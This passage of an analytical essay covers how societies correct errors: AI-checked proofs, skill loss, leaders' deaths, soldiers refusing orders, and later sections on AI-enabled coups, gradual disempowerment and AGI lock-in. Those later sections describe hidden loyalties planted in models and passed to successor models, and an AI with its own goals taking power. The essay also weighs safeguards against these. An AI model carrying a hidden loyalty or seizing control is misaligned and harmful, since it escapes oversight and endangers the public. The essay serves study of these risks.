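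In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version of the proof that a computer had checked in full. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. It exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Thirty-four were more notable, or about one in every 440 pages. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved the theorem in a different way (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

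Mathematicians had relied on this theorem for decades, and the final result was right. The human system of checking had therefore worked well on the whole, though it had not caught every error.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

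The definitions that matter for the classification fill about 5,600 lines. Reading those at a minute a line would take less than three weeks of full-time work, instead of seven years. Xena notes that the proof itself is the best evidence that the definitions are correct. A mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

Someone needs to read the Lean statement because it may differ from the paper's theorem. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Three papers without Lean code had a sign error, and OpenAI's team withdrew them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may replace a faulty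 step with a sound one, so the theorem is proved but the written argument may still be wrong. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written one. The mismatch matters much more to a reader who wants to learn from the argument than to one who only needs the result.

### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

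For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists how AI had changed their work. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract keen users of AI.

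A longer backlog of untested ideas lets a laboratory pick better ones to test, if it can choose well. The automated evaluators in Evans's study could not yet do so reliably. The backlog becomes dangerous when people act on an idea before anyone tests it, as doctors have often done with plausible treatments.

### Whether people keep the skill to check

If AI does more of the work, people need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and they may lose that ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the system in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The speed of the decline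 is worrying because these were experienced doctors. But the study was not randomized, and the clinics had become busier, which could explain some of the fall.

Randomized trials have tested how AI affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. In a 2025 study of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, access to GPT-4 improved practice work in mathematics by 48%, but when students lost access, they did 17% worse than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed almost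 all of this harm.

So how much skill people lose depends a good deal on how they use the tool, and the loss matters only for skills they still need. Few people can extract a square root by hand, and this has caused no problems because calculators are reliable and can be checked against each other. Language models are less reliable and often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than a second calculator.

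Outsiders can't easily see how much scientists check AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 academics asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The figure leaves out checks they made outside ChatGPT, such as running the code it wrote.

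Journalists also need to understand how their mistakes arise. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024 argues that a free press has to be able to find and correct its own errors, and that this is harder when an error comes from a company's model that editors cannot inspect. An editor can ask a reporter where a false quotation came from, but a model's explanation of its own mistake may also be wrong.

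### Do good tools lead to better ones?

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that tools for judging truth reinforce themselves. People with good tools can recognize and choose better ones, and Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example. People with bad tools choose badly and have trouble noticing, which Forethought illustrates with cults that cut members off from skeptical relatives. AI adds another feedback loop, because what models write today becomes training data for later models. If the argument is right, the tools that people adopt in the next few years matter a great deal.

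Forethought accepts that such loops have limits, because deceiving people takes effort and accomplices, and people who have been fooled become warier. But it thinks AI may weaken both limits, by replacing the accomplices and by changing things faster than people can adapt.

The argument is plausible, but its examples are hand-picked, and psychology is a counterexample. For decades the field used poor methods and rewarded people for using them, which by this argument should have made the problem worse. Instead, psychologists themselves exposed the problem and began to fix it, because anyone with a few hundred volunteers could repeat an experiment, whatever journal editors preferred. Bad tools are most likely to become entrenched where no such outside test exists.

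A further objection is that AI may affect judgment unevenly. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical or programming problems because a program can mark the answers. Nobody can mark an answer about whether a tax reform will work or a war is just, so training on such questions relies on what people find convincing. AI would then improve fastest where answers are easily checked. A society could end up with flawless proofs and very persuasive arguments about pensions without getting better at telling which of those arguments are right.

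The progress so far fits this pattern fairly well, but many political claims have parts that are easy to check. Suppose a minister says that burglaries fell by 20% because of her new law. In a minute, a model can find the official figures and show that she counted from an unusually bad year and that burglaries fell just as much in the country next door. It cannot prove what the law did, but a voter who knows these things is harder to mislead. Until recently, finding them out would have taken a voter a free afternoon and some training in statistics.

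## Replacing the people in power

A voter who discovers that a minister defended a law with misleading burglary figures cannot make her repeal it, but he can help vote her out. Replacing the people in charge is the last resort for correcting errors. It works even if they never admit a mistake, because their successors have less to lose by admitting it. In countries without real elections, people have had to wait until a ruler died or his soldiers and officials stopped obeying him.

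### Elections

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her government then tried to slow population growth by sterilizing people. Officials had targets to meet, and many met them with threats or force. They recorded more than eight million sterilizations in the year to March 1977. Gandhi called an election for that month, apparently expecting to win. She had censored the newspapers, so she could hardly learn from them how much people hated the programme. Her party lost the election and she lost her own seat. The next year sterilizations fell below one million.

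Voters could remove Gandhi without persuading her that she was wrong. This took some luck, because she had already postponed the election twice and could probably have done so again. She also had a reason to accept defeat, because she could stand in the next election. She won in 1980 and did not bring back forced sterilization.

### When a ruler dies

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within five weeks his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and had admitted that a supposed plot by Kremlin doctors was made up. They also stopped holding up an armistice in Korea. These men had served Stalin for years and already knew about his mistakes, but his death made it much safer to mention them. They still corrected only the errors they wanted to correct. Lysenko kept his power over biology because Khrushchev, like Stalin, supported him.

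Mao died in September 1976. A month later his successors arrested his closest political allies, and in 1977 they restored university entrance examinations. In 1978 the party cleared the name of Peng Dehuai, who had died in custody four years earlier. Soon after, it began letting families farm their own plots again.

Both reversals might have come anyway. The effect of changing leaders is hard to measure because voters and generals often remove leaders when things are going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death, and asked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

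"Do Leaders Matter?" finds that economic growth changed when a leader died in office, but only in autocracies. It estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points in autocracies. The effect was especially strong where the autrocrat had no parties or legislature to contend with. It disappeared when the deaths were falsely dated five or six years earlier, as it should if the deaths caused it.

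On average, though, growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died, but elsewhere it fell. Death removes good rulers as readily as bad ones, while an election at least lets people choose which to remove.

Easterly and Pennings are more sceptical in *Leader Value Added* (2020), which found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democrats. The two studies' findings on autocrats conflict, but both are compatible with leaders mattering, because it is easier to show that 57 changes of leader were unusual as a group than to identify which leader was good. Easterly and Pennings also found that average growth during a leader's tenure is almost no guide to what that leader contributed, so the Chinese figures are poor evidence about Mao in particular,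 and the famine is much better evidence.

A ruler's death rarely ends the system he ran. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still in place through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). ScienceBlog reports that the figure was only 43% when dictators left in other ways, such as coups and civil wars. That comparison exaggerates how stable regimes are after a dictator's death, since coups mostly happen in regimes that are already weak. But Frantz gives a good reason for the stability: the officials and generals a dictator leaves behind want to carry on as before.

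Assassinating an autocrat seems to make a move towards democracy more likely. Jones and Olken's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (NBER, 2008) compares assassinations with failed attempts, which often differ only by luck. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the autocrat was killed than if he survived. Part of that gap may arise because rulers who survive an attempt have a reason to tighten control.

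### Newcomers in science

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win mostly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had recently published with about 31,000 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

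After a star scientist died, the scientist's co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Chance cannot explain this shift in who was writing. Because the co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by around 5%, though that rise could be chance.

Most of the new authors came from other fields. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a star in his own field. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where his collaborators were a close-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to grants and journals.

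This doesn't prove that the star scientists were wrong, since a field can change direction without having made a mistake. Earlier studies also found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory, and particle physics, with its enormous teams, may work differently. But the result shows that eminent people can deter others from objecting without doing anything to stop them. Hume had a similar fear about the authority of Descartes.

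### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A ruler needs soldiers or police to clear a square of protesters. In May 1989, while students were occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing, the Chinese government sent in troops, and crowds blocked their trucks and argued with them. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near the capital, refused to lead his men against the demonstrators. The government put other officers in charge of his troops and brought in units from several regions. On the night of 3 June, the troops fought their way into the city and killed at least several hundred people. A court martial sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

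East Germany's leaders had publicly supported China's crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, so the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 had reason to be afraid. Several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them, though some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the crowd pass. This reflected a reluctance to be responsible for a massacre more than a mutiny. Historians still argue about what orders the men had been given.

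The refusal was clearer in Moscow. In August 1991, a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Alpha's officers refused, some army units went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Conscience was one reason the officers refused, but they could also expect to take the blame again. That January, Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, where civilians died, and Gorbachev had then denied giving the order.

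One general's refusal did not stop the government in Beijing, because it had plenty of other generals and two weeks to find one who would obey. The plotters in Moscow did not have time to look for replacements and had no confidence that the next unit would obey. One refusal also makes others more likely, much as people who are waiting to see how many others join a protest are more likely to join as it grows.

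Refusal can also endanger a legitimate government. In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the army's commanders declined to defend the elected government. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across the country went on strike. He gave up after four days.

### How long regimes last

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, so over many years, small differences in *p* lead to very large differences in the chance of survival.

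| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001% | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Real regimes do not face a constant risk, but the table gives a rough idea of what it would take to make one permanent. A ruler who never died would probably not be enough. Of the 79 regimes whose dictators died in office, about 13% fell within the following year. If a ruler dies in office every twenty years, these deaths add at most about 0.65 percentage points to the yearly risk. Without them, a yearly risk of 2% would fall to 1.35%, and the chance of lasting a century would rise only from 0.13 to 0.26. Most of the danger comes from generals, crowds and foreign armies, and the regime would have to remove nearly all of it to bring the yearly risk down to 0.1%.

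The number of regimes matters as well. If twenty independent states each have a 0.1% yearly risk of falling, there is an 86% chance that at least one falls within a century, compared with 10% for a single world government with the same yearly risk. When one of several states falls, its people may try something its neighbours would not allow.

### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could let a handful of people seize a country. Their argument has roughly these premises:

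1. Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of those people's work.
3. A small group could make the systems loyal to itself.
4. Courts, rivals and the public would not stop the group in time.

They describe several ways a group could get that loyalty. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could hide a loyalty in models that the army later buys. If those models help build the next generation, they might pass that loyalty on. Or a few people could have sole use of the strongest models for a time, and use them to plan, break into computers or design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

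The need for cooperation is well established, though Beijing shows that a ruler needs only enough people, not everyone. The claim that AI could do these people's work is more doubtful. Clerks are much easier to replace than soldiers, whose work requires a person or machine in the street. Drones already do some of that work, but people still build, move and repair them. However, a coup needs to control only the capital for a few days, and holding the country afterwards depends more on paperwork, surveillance and propaganda, which suit AI better. A president who already commands an army might therefore benefit from AI well before a group that has to build one.

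Loyalty is the premise people can do most about, because AI companies can train models to refuse to help with a coup. Whether that is safer than relying on soldiers depends on how likely soldiers are to refuse. Suppose a coup needs ten units and fails if at least three refuse. If each commander independently has an even chance of refusing, the coup fails about 95% of the time. If one model runs all ten units and has the same chance of refusing, the coup fails only half the time. But if the chance of refusal is just 5% in both cases, the coup fails about 1% of the time with commanders and 5% with the model, since the model's refusal stops all ten units. A model would be a better safeguard than any army in history if it had reliably learned to refuse, but a worse one than any if it had a hidden loyalty.

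A plotter also has to trust his AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that he could not easily use people to control the AI while using it to replace them. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a careless one might go ahead and expose everyone else to it.

A coup that needs fewer people is less likely to be leaked in time to stop it. But rival companies and governments would have AI of their own. The argument that AI makes coups harder to stop is much stronger if one group gets far ahead of the others, or if a government uses the same few systems in its army, police and ministries.

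### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that people could lose control without any coup. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work and thought.
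3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and AI pursues whatever harmful incentives already exist more effectively than people did.
4. The losses spread, because companies that gain economically can use their money to influence politics and culture.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to survive.

People could lose power to AI without anyone wanting that to happen. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. The general strike that helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in 1920 worked because Germany could not run without its workers. Workers would have less of that leverage if AI could do their jobs.

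About 60% of American national income goes to labour today. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while that share falls to 6%. Total wages would double, and most people might be quite content, although they would direct a much smaller part of what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. If the price of land also rose twentyfold, wages would buy only a tenth as much land as before. Disempowerment could then become absolute, because people could struggle to afford food or a home even in a very rich economy.

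One objection to the starting point is that plenty of governments have needed their people and still treated them terribly. Mao's government depended on peasants and let millions of them starve. Being needed gives people leverage, but it does not guarantee that they can use it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that present institutions are far from perfect, but reply that institutions which depend on people have had to keep enough of them alive or eventually collapse.

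A better objection is that people without economic power often keep political power. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. Norway already had elections, courts and a free press when it began earning huge sums from oil in the 1970s, and it has not become less democratic since, whereas many states that found oil under an autocrat are still autocracies. This suggests a country with strong institutions could also live off AI without becoming less democratic. But Norwegians still staff their army, their ministries and most of their economy, so Norway's example doesn't cover a state that can do without its people altogether.

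People could also own the AI, directly or through the government, and spend the profits. The law would have to keep protecting that ownership against companies and officials with strong reasons to change it, so the argument depends heavily on the claim about spreading losses. That claim is plausible, since rich industries already lobby for favourable rules, but it is far from certain. Factory owners in nineteenth-century Britain were rich and well connected, and Parliament still restricted child labour, though it took decades.

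The weakest step in the argument is from a loss of influence to a permanent loss. If the change is slow, people have time to notice it and vote for something else. While voters still control the government, it could tax AI or reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will happen, because each change would look sensible at the time and no country would want to fall behind. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent a permanent loss. That may well be true, but people had no plan for most of the problems that industrialization caused either, and they worked out remedies as they went along. They could do that because they still had votes, strikes and newspapers, so this reply holds only to the extent that those are protected.

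### Goals that outlast their authors

Finnveden has also written, with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most detailed argument that AI could make a regime last almost for ever. *AGI and Lock-in* concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Its main steps are these:

1. People could record a set of goals in digital form and preserve it almost perfectly.
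2. AGI systems could pursue those goals faithfully and run every institution needed to enforce them.
3. Such institutions would not suffer from the deaths, successions and changes of heart that have ended earlier regimes.
4. If they were also far stronger than any rival, nothing on earth could remove them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technically possible for such an order to last for millions of years, but they do not predict that anyone will create one.

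Computers can preserve a written goal by keeping many copies and correcting any that differs from the rest. But someone also has to decide how the goal applies in situations that its writers never imagined. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's equal protection clause allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that segregated public schools violated the same clause, although the wording hadn't changed. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that a regime could store whole minds as well as texts. It could ask an unaltered copy of an early AI how to apply a rule, then restore the copy to its original state so that it didn't change over time.

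That would prevent drift, but it would also keep the guardians from learning, so they might misunderstand a world that has changed. Guardians that can learn, however, may change their minds. The regime could let most of its systems learn and use the old copies only to check them. This would help, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for a million years.

It is a larger assumption that the AI would faithfully pursue the goals it was given. Developers still find it hard to make models behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and hidden flaws would matter far more in a system that nobody could later correct. Better methods may solve this problem, but they would also make lock-in more feasible, which would increase the need for safety work to prevent it.

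The table of yearly risks gives another reason for caution. A regime with a one-in-a-million yearly risk has only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Nobody could learn from experience that the risk was so low, because a thousand years without trouble would be almost equally likely if the risk were ten times higher. Confidence in such a figure has to come from theory, and even a small chance that the theory is wrong matters more than the figure.

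Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, relied on a similar idea to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls the idea one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He based that discussion partly on informal notes by Riedel.

These objections apply mostly to the claim that a regime could last millions of years. They are much weaker against the claim that one could last two or three centuries, which is still long enough for generations of people to spend their whole lives under it. To hold on that long, a ruler would need to keep the yearly risk of losing power to roughly 0.1%, and loyal machines that did the work of soldiers and informers might be enough to achieve this.

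A society could also entrench something worth keeping. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters had seen the German parliament vote away its own powers in 1933. A rule that only protects people's ability to change the other rules can prevent lock-in if someone enforces it.

### Whether courts and voters gain as much

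All three arguments assume that AI helps rulers more than the people who are supposed to restrain them, which may be wrong in much of ordinary politics. A government has thousands of officials to draft a budget, while an opposition member of parliament may have two assistants to read it. A language model that reads a thousand pages in minutes helps her far more than it helps the ministry. Courts could use AI to get through their backlogs, which run to tens of millions of cases in India and let officials delay almost any challenge. Voters could ask it what became of each promise in the last manifesto. In Hirschman's terms, AI makes voice much easier, especially for people with the smallest staffs.

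But making arguments easier to produce does not make anybody obey a court. Courts have no armies, so when a judge rules that an order is illegal, she depends on officials and soldiers to stop carrying it out. If machines carry out the order, her reasoning makes no difference unless somebody has built them to comply with her ruling. AI could therefore improve almost every stage of a dispute between a court and a president and still leave the president stronger.

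Governments also choose when to buy AI and for whom. An army can have the latest systems years before parliament has agreed on rules for its own use of AI. A legislature that controls the budget can insist on equal access, but only while the government still needs its approval.

### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to agree that no AI system may help anyone, including the head of a company or state, seize power illegally. Outside auditors would check models and their training records for hidden loyalties. Several separate bodies would get access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had exclusive access, and governments would buy AI from more than one developer.

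In a related proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, especially those doing government work, should refuse illegal orders, just as the law expects human officials to. This would preserve some of the check that the officers in Moscow provided, without depending on anyone's courage. But laws are often unclear when it matters most. In a disputed election, both candidates may claim to be the lawful president, and a model that waits for the courts helps whoever holds power in the meantime. A ruler who controls parliament can also change the law first, which is how Hitler got most of his powers.

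A model can also be wrong to refuse. If it treated a legitimate emergency order as a coup, it could leave people without help during a flood or an invasion. This is a reason to let a model decline and report to several authorities, but not to let it act on its own against the government.

For the slower kind of loss, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have and finding ways to protect it. Simple measures include the share of income that goes to wages and the share of official decisions that a person makes. A government could also deliberately keep people in certain jobs. Juries are an old example, since a judge could decide most cases faster alone. An army could require several human officers to approve any use of force against civilians, even if software could give the order sooner. The delay would sometimes lead to deaths, but someone could still do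 what the acting party chief did in Leipzig.
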